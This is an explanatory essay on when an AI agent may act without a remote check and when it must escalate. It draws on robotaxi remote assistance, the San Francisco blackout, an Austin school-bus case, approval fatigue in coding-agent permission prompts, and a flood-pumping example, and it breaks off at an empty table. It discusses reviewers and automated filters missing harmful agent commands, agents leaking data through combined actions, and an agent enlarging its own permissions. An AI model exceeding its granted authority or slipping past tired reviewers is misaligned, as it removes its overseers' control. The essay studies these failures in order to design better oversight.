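# Which safety decisions an AI agent may take offline and which it must escalate

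## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, either in software, such as issuing a refund or editing a record, or through a machine, such as steering a car. Operators often add a stronger check, either a larger model in a data centre or a person at a console, that can approve, correct or refuse what the agent proposes. This check requires a working link and a reviewer with time to answer. When the link drops or the reviewer is busy, an agent that would normally ask needs another instruction, which its designers must write in advance.

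### Acting, asking and holding

The agent has three options. It can take a local decision, using only what it has on board. It can escalate, which means referring the decision to the remote check and waiting for the answer. Or it can hold, which means leaving the action undone for now. Similarly, a shop assistant might phone the manager, who acts as the remote check, before refunding a purchase without a receipt. If the manager doesn't pick up, the assistant can decide locally and pay the refund anyway, keep trying to escalate while the queue grows, or hold by putting the goods behind the counter and asking the customer to come back tomorrow, which inconveniences the customer.

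Remote human involvement ranges from giving advice to driving the vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes two definitions from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving. In remote assistance, a person sends information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, provides for a "remote intervention operator" who may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes but may not drive. A remotely driven car loses its driver when the link breaks. Rules are harder to write for a car that was only waiting for confirmation, because it can still drive itself.

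An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several agents share one person who is only occasionally available. An agent with a question pending can continue work that does not depend on the answer, or search existing records, and it withdraws the question if the search succeeds first. *AutoSwarm* (2026), which describes a way of coordinating groups of agents, likewise suspends only the execution that needs the reply. If the waiting period ends without a reply, the question stays open, and silence does not count as acceptance. *AutoSwarm* also checks for circular waiting, where the respondent cannot answer until the asker has finished.

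Whether an agent can wait for a remote check depends on two durations. Time to harm is how long the agent can wait before the delay causes damage. Time to answer is how long the check takes to reply, including the queue and the human's response time. Water from a burst pipe may reach the flat below in ten minutes, and the plumber may take up to an hour to call back, so the tenant shuts the valve without asking. Time to answer can lengthen when many agents need help at once, as it did for driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

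### Why "always ask" and "stop when in doubt" are incomplete

"Always ask" is an appealing rule when the agent is unreliable. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) warns that an agent that fails to escalate when it is wrong will spread its errors at scale. The paper also notes that every tool call and committed change contains an implicit decision not to ask. Taken literally, then, the rule would cover each sensor reading and each line of a log, and an agent that refers everything saves its operator no work. The rule causes a more serious problem when nobody replies, because the agent then always holds, although no one has considered whether holding is right for the action in question.

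Practical rules require an agent to escalate only some decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend alone. On a long task, it can pause, notify a human and resume after approval. This works well for an email or a purchase, which can usually wait an afternoon. But none of the three conditions covers whether anyone can answer or what happens during the pause.

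"Stop when in doubt" does cover the silent link, and it is good advice for many machines. The formal version for road vehicles is the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip, much as a driver who feels faint pulls onto the shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for United Nations guidance, gives examples that include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

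These are not equally safe. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, and Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this may still be too high. The stop itself can do harm. Several of the teleoperation paper's researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this strategy unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes more generally that a manoeuvre meant as a safe fallback might itself cause a collision.

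Stopping can also create a new need for the remote check. Kröger and Brettin list a broken radio connection among the reasons for a vehicle to stop, and they report that ISO 23793-1, an international standard from 2024, always requires human interaction before operation resumes. A car that stopped because it lost contact may therefore need contact to start again. Until then it stays where it stopped, which was on the road in the Wuhan stoppage. The EU rules are looser and can accept the vehicle's own self-checks.

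### Terms for failure

Engineers have terms for what a system does after a fault, but they do not all use them the same way. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found the published definitions partly ambiguous and proposed a stricter set.

A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when something fails. If a lift's cable snaps, for example, the brakes clamp the rails and hold the cabin in place. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function, at least until it can reach a harmless state, as when an airliner that loses one engine flies on to an airport. Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full normal performance, but much of the literature they review uses the looser sense given here. That sense suits an agent that has lost its connection, because it has usually lost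 some ability too.

Graceful degradation means giving up functions step by step as resources run out. For example, a phone with a low battery dims its screen and stops fetching mail but still makes calls. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a similar term, *fail soft*, as selectively shutting down affected functions that are not essential.

Whether something counts as fail-safe depends on where one draws its boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two motors. A motor that goes slack and applies no force when it develops a fault is fail-safe. The steering as a whole may carry on at full or reduced strength, depending on what the other motor can deliver. If the other motor cannot steer the car safely, the car is unsafe even though the faulty motor is fail-safe. Similarly, when an agent holds because its link has dropped, its software is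 in a harmless state, but the thing it controls may not be. Their labels also apply only to a stated combination of faults, so showing that a design copes with a lost link does not show that it copes with a lost link and a broken sensor together.

A design fails open if it allows an action when it cannot reach the check that applies to that action, and fails closed if it refuses. For example, when a shop's card terminal loses its connection to the bank, the shop can fail open by accepting the payment or fail closed by turning the customer away. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that fails closed, so no action proceeds unless every applicable layer of enforcement actively carries out its part. Failing closed is a natural default for security, but it can conflict with physical safety. In a burning building,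 unlocking an electronic door lets people out but also lets strangers in.

### Terms for judgement

A cascade is a series of classifiers in which the first stage uses little compute to settle the easy cases and passes the rest to a stronger one. Airport security works this way when everyone walks through a metal detector and only those who set it off are searched by hand. An agent that runs a local model and passes harder cases to a larger remote model is also a cascade, but it may be unable to reach the larger model.

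The first-stage filter can make two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks a harmless action, as when a bank declines a purchase its customer makes on holiday. A miss lets a harmful action through, as when the bank approves a thief's purchase. Making the filter stricter generally reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and for an agent in the field, a false alarm can prevent an urgent repair.

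Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often that confidence proves right. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration on average can hide large errors in individual conditions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred several language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. In individual conditions, however, it ranged from 38 percentage points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on judging toxic comments. An operator who checked only the average would have trusted the model even where it was overconfident.

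### Competence and authority

Calibration is relevant to whether an agent is competent to make a decision, which is a separate question from whether anyone has authorised it to do so. Discussions of escalation often confuse the two. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's competencies, the reasoning powers that make it effective, from its authority, which defines what it may do and what it can require of others. For example, a police officer has the authority to make arrests, which a bystander does not gain by having better eyesight.

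In software, access to a tool is easily mistaken for permission to use it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can construct a valid order to a stockbroker but is not authorized to place one. An agent can also have permission without the knowledge it needs, just as a newly licensed driver is allowed to drive on an icy night without knowing how to handle a skid. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that has an ability and permission to use it, but does not know enough to judge whether other agents deserve its trust.

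An agent may need to escalate because it lacks the competence to proceed or because it lacks the authority. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, cover both reasons when they write that an agent pauses because it "cannot or should not" proceed alone. The rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mixes the two. Its confidence condition tests competence, while its spending limit restricts the agent's authority, however confident the agent is. Safin and Balta add that whether an action needs approval depends on the system's design, while whether it can be undone depends on the action itself. For example, requiring a manager to approve a file deletion does not make the deletion reversible.

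A better local model may therefore make the agent competent to decide more things offline, but it can't give the agent the authority to do so. People have to grant that authority before contact fails. They can give two kinds of permission: a standing permission, which lets the agent take an action without asking, and a conditional permission, which applies only when contact has failed and delay would do harm. Parents, for example, may let a babysitter hand out biscuits whenever she likes, but let her agree to hospital treatment only if the child is badly hurt and neither parent picks up. Tallam adds the principle that authority can shrink but never grow as one party delegates it to another. An agent that could enlarge its own permissions during an outage would violate this principle.

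An agent bound to a list of permitted actions will stand by in some emergencies, because no list will cover them all. One can object that this is too rigid, since hardly anyone blames people who break a car window without permission to rescue a child on a hot day. But an agent's belief that it faces an emergency can come from a faulty sensor or a forged message, and the remote check exists partly to correct such beliefs. Conditional permissions answer part of the objection by letting people consider foreseeable emergencies calmly and beforehand, but they don't help with unforeseeable ones.

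### An invented example: the pumping station

In this invented case, an agent runs a remote pumping station on low farmland. The pumps lift water from a drainage canal into a river, which keeps the canal from spilling into a town. A small computer at the station runs the agent's local model. The remote check is a larger model at the water utility's control room, backed up by a duty engineer. A single satellite link connects the station to both. Heavy rain weakens the signal, so the link is least reliable when the canal is rising fastest.

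The agent can technically carry out five actions.

| Action | What it does | If the action is a mistake | If the agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | Reports water levels, flow and pump temperature | Costs a little power | The agent works from old readings |
| Slow a pump | Eases the load on an overheating motor | The canal rises somewhat faster until the agent restores the speed | The motor may burn out |
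| Restart a pump controller | Clears many software faults, with the pump off in the meantime | The controller may not come back, and a technician has to drive out | A faulty pump stays faulty |
| Open the relief gate | Sends canal water onto a farmer's field and away from the town | The farmer loses a crop for nothing | The town may flood |
| Install a firmware update | Replaces the software that controls the pumps | A defective or forged update could disable the whole station | A known flaw stays in place for longer |

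The relief gate is the hardest of the five cases. The agent can close it again within minutes, but that won't remove the water already on the field or save the crop. Keeping the gate closed in a rising flood damages the town instead. This case also shows most clearly the difference between competence and authority. The local model might well predict the crest of the flood better than a tired engineer at three in the morning, but a better prediction would not determine who may sacrifice a farmer's crop to protect other people's houses. The firmware update, by contrast, can usually wait a day because the station can keep running on the old version, even though the agent may have the file and the technical access to install it.

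## How fast, how available and how accurate the remote check is

Suppose the canal at the pumping station will overflow in forty minutes, and the relief gate must be open for fifteen minutes to prevent it. The time to harm is then twenty-five minutes. For an overheating pump motor it might be three minutes, and for the firmware update several days. Designers should compare each of these times with the time to answer before they consider anything else about the decision. If the answer would come too late, the agent has to decide on its own whether to act or hold, however good the duty engineer's judgement is.

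The time to harm and the time to answer both vary, so the comparison should use a short estimate of the first and a long estimate of the second. A median or average can hide slow answers. Suppose a support centre answers 99 requests in ten seconds each and the hundredth in five minutes. Its median is ten seconds and its average about thirteen, but an agent with only one minute to spare would get the hundredth answer too late. An answer may also never come, so the designer has to pick a deadline, find out how often the remote check misses it under bad conditions, and have the agent treat anything later as no answer.

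### Link latency and human response time

The time to get an answer includes sending the request over the link, waiting for a person to be free, giving that person time to look at the situation and decide, and sending the reply back. Most published figures cover only transmission, which is usually the shortest part.

In 2026, seven US driverless-vehicle companies reported the one-way delays between their vehicles and their remote assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compiled these figures in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

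| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad (medians) | None published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None published | None published |
| Tesla | None published | None published |

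A car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of this size can be dangerous when a person is steering the car remotely. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

Besides link latency, the senator's letter requested the average and worst-case time from when a vehicle generates a request until a human begins to deal with it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, gave no figure and answered that the safety of Aurora's trucks should not depend on whether anyone responds. Waymo's letter gave the link latencies in milliseconds and put the average total time, including the assistant's review, at "a matter of seconds". None of the seven letters contains a worst-case time for the human part.

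If "a matter of seconds" means ten, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 140 metres during the wait. The link's round trip to a US centre would take about 3% of that time, so a faster link would barely shorten the wait. Waymo adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an assistant replies. That is reassuring about the typical request, but a designer also needs to know how long the remaining cars wait, which an average over all requests doesn't show.

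All seven companies also withheld how often their vehicles ask for help, so outsiders cannot work out how busy the assistants are. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 vehicles. They don't watch the vehicles continuously. Each answers a request from the fleet, then becomes available for another. Fewer than 70 may be eligible to answer a particular request, because Waymo matches requests only with people certified for that type and reserves the most complex work for a team based in the United States.

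*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Seventy assistants would then have nearly 290 vehicles each. That ratio alone doesn't prove that the centre is too small, because Waymo expects to adjust its staffing and says that requests per mile have fallen substantially as its software has improved. A rough calculation suggests that the centre has more than enough capacity on an ordinary day. The fleet drove about four million miles a week in February, or roughly 400 miles a minute. Assuming each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer one request for every three miles driven. They couldn't keep up in San Francisco because requests arrived faster than usual.

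### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written in the days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but this time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the confirmation requests created a backlog.

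Waymo (2026) later gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours Waymo saw no notable trouble at them. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, and response times lengthened. Cars waiting for confirmation stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

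Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car manually, which the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says happened at least 63 times. SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 hearing also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than vehicles.

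Waymo objects that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no stop of two minutes or more. The cars mostly handled the task well, and a fairly small share of cases caused the harm. It is hard to judge how much harm each stop caused, because the count includes every stop of at least two minutes and Waymo has not published the durations.

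*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator on behalf of SFMTA and the city's emergency services, describes some of the consequences. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's emergency services hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a working fire in the same hour, another Waymo car fully blocked the street to an additional fire unit. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes after the first call.

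Fire crews had also found a Waymo car blocking traffic at the burning substation, where the first unit arrived at 2:20 p.m. They had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in. This was well before the surge in requests that Waymo dates to 5 p.m., so the backlog can't explain every obstruction that day.

The hotline was also a remote check of a kind, since a firefighter who wants a driverless car out of the way has to reach someone who can move it. It too became overloaded. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, a large majority of it on hold. One staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because the city received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. Most of those calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, and SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot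 cleanly separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout. It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was less sure at first and considered whether the wireless network had failed or the cars had rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that Waymo sorted, queued and assigned requests poorly, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo's explanation supports the overload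 theory but doesn't show how well the company sorted its queue. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The order of the answers matters then, because a car at the back cannot use its permission to proceed until the one in front has also received an answer.

Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of requests its cars send. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross dark signals with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert so the company can react sooner. SFCTA reports that at the March hearing Waymo apologised and described further training for the people who answer the emergency hotline, as well as a triage system. It declined to say when it would add operational capacity. It also declined to give the ratio of its remote operators to its fleet, although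 it had published both worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

### Correlated demand

A shared pool of assistants is economical because vehicles seldom all need help at once. If 3,000 cars ran into unrelated problems at an average rate of 100 a minute, the number in any minute would usually stay within ten or twenty of that average, and a centre that could handle 140 would rarely fall behind. This estimate no longer holds when one cause affects many cars. A blackout raises the average for every car in the district for as long as it lasts, so a centre staffed using months of quiet data could be far too small during a blackout, when its answers may affect an ambulance.

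The companies do not disclose request rates, so the rates in this example are assumed. Seventy assistants who take 30 seconds per request can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits 600 ÷ 140 minutes, or about four minutes and seventeen seconds, before an assistant looks at its request. The assistants still take 30 seconds per request, and measurements of link latency would not show the delay.

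The example is too simple in one respect, because a car waiting for an answer does not send new requests. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every fifteen minutes while it is moving, which gives the same 200 requests a minute at the start. The queue then levels off when 900 cars, almost a third of the fleet, are standing still, because the 2,100 still moving send only 140 requests a minute. Each stop lasts nearly six and a half minutes. Real streets may be worse, because a stopped car can create a new problem for the car behind it.

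A queue also outlasts its cause. If the rate in the simpler example fell back to 100 requests a minute, the assistants could clear only 40 queued requests a minute, so the backlog of 600 would take fifteen minutes to clear. In San Francisco, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, although slow retrieval and continuing congestion probably also contributed.

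The company in the example could stop the queue from growing by having 100 assistants on duty instead of 70. It could also cut requests by 30%, which is what marking a blackout region is meant to achieve, or take vehicles off the road. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Speed matters for all three options. Two minutes into the surge, only 120 requests are waiting and the delay is under a minute. In San Francisco, service was suspended 55 minutes after requests rose.

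Alternatively, the assistants could work faster. At 21 seconds per request, 70 people could handle 200 requests a minute, but they would have a third less time to look at each scene. Working faster costs no extra money, and people under pressure may well do it without being told to.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, used queueing theory to work out how many people a support centre for driverless cars needs when tasks arrive in large batches. The batches come from look-ahead assistance, in which a car that predicts trouble further along sends its current state to the centre. A computer simulates several ways the situation could develop, and a different assistant decides what the car should do in each one. The car then has an answer ready when it arrives, which could reduce the time to answer to nearly zero, but each request creates work for many people.

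In an ordinary queue, random variations tend to even out as the centre grows. Daw and colleagues let the batches grow in proportion to the staff, and proved that the queue then behaves like a reservoir whose level jumps when a batch arrives and drains until the next one. In this model, a larger centre's queue is no smoother, because its jumps are larger too. They still found remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car, and they mention disasters as another setting in which work arrives in large batches. A blackout is one example, although its batch consists of the same question from many cars rather than many questions from one car.

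The next common cause may not involve traffic lights. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes a storm in November 2026 in which several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its service again. The article does not mention the load on remote assistants, so it is not evidence of a second backlog, but a fix for dark traffic signals would not have helped these cars. For the pumping station, the equivalent is heavy rain across the whole district. If the utility runs forty stations with one duty engineer, the relevant response time is how long the engineer takes to answer when all forty canals are rising.

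### A wrong answer in Austin

The remote check can also be wrong even when it is quick and available. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

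The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, four before the assistant replied and one behind the Waymo. There was no crash.

The remote link worked and someone answered, but asking made the result worse. The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. Most arguments for escalation assume that the person who answers knows better than the agent, but in this case that person did not know better about the one fact that mattered.

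NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no. Its account is preliminary, and Koopman expects the final one to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Senator Markey's office raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information, though the assistant was in Michigan, one of Waymo's US locations, and not overseas. One error is little evidence of how often assistants are wrong, and calculating an error rate would require the number of questions they answer, which Waymo keeps confidential. Austin's school district had already reported several similar incidents that school year, in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, and the month before, Waymo had issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

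All the companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. If a remote assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. This protection is weaker when the car requests help identifying something, because it has less to check the answer against.

The car still has its own evidence, and a single reply need not override it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car estimates a 90% chance that a school bus is active, and that remote assistants judge this correctly 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 such scenes, 900 have an active bus, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. In the other 100, they correctly answer "No" 98 times. After a "No", there is therefore still about a 16% chance (18 in 116) that children are boarding the bus. That risk is far too high to take to save a minute, so the car should stay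 put and ask a second person. An equally reliable answer would be good enough for deciding whether to drive around a cardboard box.

### How accuracy falls as requests mount

Software companies have published better measurements of reviewers than robotaxi companies have. Many coding agents ask their user for permission before they run a command, so the user acts as the remote check, even though they are at the same desk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these commands. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, wanted to compare manual approval with an automated check that judges each command. The later discussion of classifier cascades explains how the automated check works.

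A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

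Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The other figures in the comparison can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column matters most to anyone who plans to put a person behind an automated filter. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, people caught 6, or about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The count is small, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder than average for people. Counting a refusal by either the check or a person as a catch raises the total from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. When two checks tend to miss the same things, using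 both gives much less protection than their separate scores suggest.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The automated check's rate stayed flat. In real use, Anthropic found, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people still object when a request is rarer and gives them something substantial to judge.

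These figures warrant caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone with a real database to lose might read more carefully. The experiment also measured misses but not false alarms. A coder interrupted by each prompt differs from a trained assistant whose whole job is to answer requests. The 13.6% cannot be applied to a robotaxi centre or to the duty engineer at the water utility. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

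Other evidence supports the decline with repetition, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Improvement in the agents' code seems unlikely to explain this, because the shift tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Rising approval doesn't prove that bad code got through, but it is what one would expect if reviewers were looking less closely.

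Some reviews fail because of what the reviewer is shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had gone through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, displaying a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The remote engineer at the pumping station would have the same difficulty with a message that read "open gate 2?" and gave no water levels.

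These findings suggest that an agent does not become safer each time its designers add another question. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of a filter for a coding agent. One asks its reviewer five times, and the reviewer reads each request. The other asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth routine approval the reviewer is clicking without reading and so approves a malicious action. The paper concludes that the safest escalation rate is below 100%, and that designers should treat human attention as a budget.

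Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions in a long session. A selective filter refers eight of them to a person, among a handful of prompts, and lets two through. At the 17% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the person stops 1.4 on average. A filter that refers everything shows the person all ten, but among so many other prompts that the catch rate is 5%, also from the experiment, and the person stops 0.5 on average. The second result is worse even though the person saw every harmful action. Both are poor, which is a reason to want better reviewers as well as fewer prompts.

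Fatigue also makes approval records a less reliable guide to what an agent may do without asking. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Their approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than trust, and even five hundred approvals in a row may be weak evidence that an action is safe enough for a standing permission. A utility deciding whether its agent can safely restart a pump controller alone should look at what happened after past restarts and at what a restart could do if it went wrong.

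## Sorting actions before contact is lost

Since people have to grant permissions before contact fails, the utility needs a written list that classifies each of its agent's actions. Ambulance services have used such lists for decades. They distinguish "offline" medical direction, which physicians write in advance, from "online" direction, in which a physician or nurse gives orders over the radio. *Organizing Quality Control in EMS* (1988), an article in the ambulance trade magazine JEMS, also counts training requirements and later audits of patient charts as offline direction. A crew that acts offline is therefore still under medical direction, but the physician gave the instructions earlier, for a type of patient, without knowing about this particular one.

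### What to ask about each action

Designers need to know whether the agent can undo an action, and a command called "undo" is weak evidence that it can. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. In the paper's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it again. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A more careful procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged, with the agent's mistake still in it.

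An outage makes the second requirement harder to meet. If the saved copy is on a server at the other end of the link, the agent can't restore anything until contact returns. The list should therefore count an action as reversible only if the agent can reverse it with what it has on board. Reversing the action must also undo the harm, so opening the relief gate doesn't count, even though the agent can close it again.

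The risk of waiting depends on how soon harm could occur and how long an answer would take. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on automation in software security, makes a similar comparison by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, the designers must either let the system act without individual approval or not automate the action at all.

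The remaining question is whether the agent is competent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements when performance data show that an agent is reliable. For an emergency action, the data must show that the agent can both recognise the emergency and carry out the action. Opening the relief gate takes one command, but a thousand successful tests of the gate's motor would not show whether the agent can tell a coming flood from a faulty sensor. Serious floods are too rare to provide a long record, so the utility would have to test the agent on recorded and simulated floods.

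### Four classes

The answers sort actions into four classes.

| Class | Which actions belong in it | What the agent does when it cannot get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | A mistake is cheap or the agent can undo it, and the agent has shown that it does the task well | Acts as usual |
| Conditional permission | A mistake is costly, but waiting may do more harm, and the agent has shown that it recognises the situation | Acts only if it has tried to make contact and the stated conditions hold |
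| Never without an answer | A mistake is costly and the action can wait, or the agent lacks the competence or authority to decide | Holds |
| Protective action | The action reduces a danger, and taking it needlessly costs little | Acts at once, even if unsure |

Standing permissions and protective actions both let the agent act without asking. A standing permission relies on the agent's judgement, so the utility should withdraw it if that judgement turns out to be poor. A protective action has to be acceptable even when the agent judges poorly, much as anyone on a factory floor may press the emergency stop. The condition that needless use must do little harm rules out actions like a car's emergency braking in traffic, which can cause a collision.

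An action missing from the list belongs in the class that needs an answer. Waghmare and Sufi's software similarly gives the strictest rating to any tool it does not recognise. People can disagree about where a listed action belongs. When Sufi, with help from an AI system, reviewed the draft ratings of 148 software tools, he agreed with 75, rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had, and six as easier. Most of the disagreement over a utility's list may therefore be about what "undo" means.

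The same action can belong in different classes in different situations. The Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Base Contact Requirements* (2025) shows how to write rules for this. A crew that gives a patient's heart an electric shock to correct its rhythm must normally contact a hospital while starting the treatment. If the patient's circulation is still adequate, the crew must make contact before starting. It must also make contact before using electrical pulses to pace a heart that beats more than 40 times a minute. Sicker patients can't wait, so the county lets the crew start treatment and contact the hospital at the same time. An agent with a slow but working link could handle some actions the same way, starting them at once and stopping if they fail the remote check.

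Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent that reads a customer file and then sends an email can leak the file, even if each action would be harmless alone. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore requires approval for any tool that could send data to an unapproved destination. They replayed recorded agent runs, which included 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action. Their rule would have required approval at all 29, compared with 18 for a filter that only separates reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added nine approval requests to the simpler filter's 1,895. All of the improvement came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaks, so it may not carry over to agents that don't use the web.

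### The pumping station's list

| Action | Class | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
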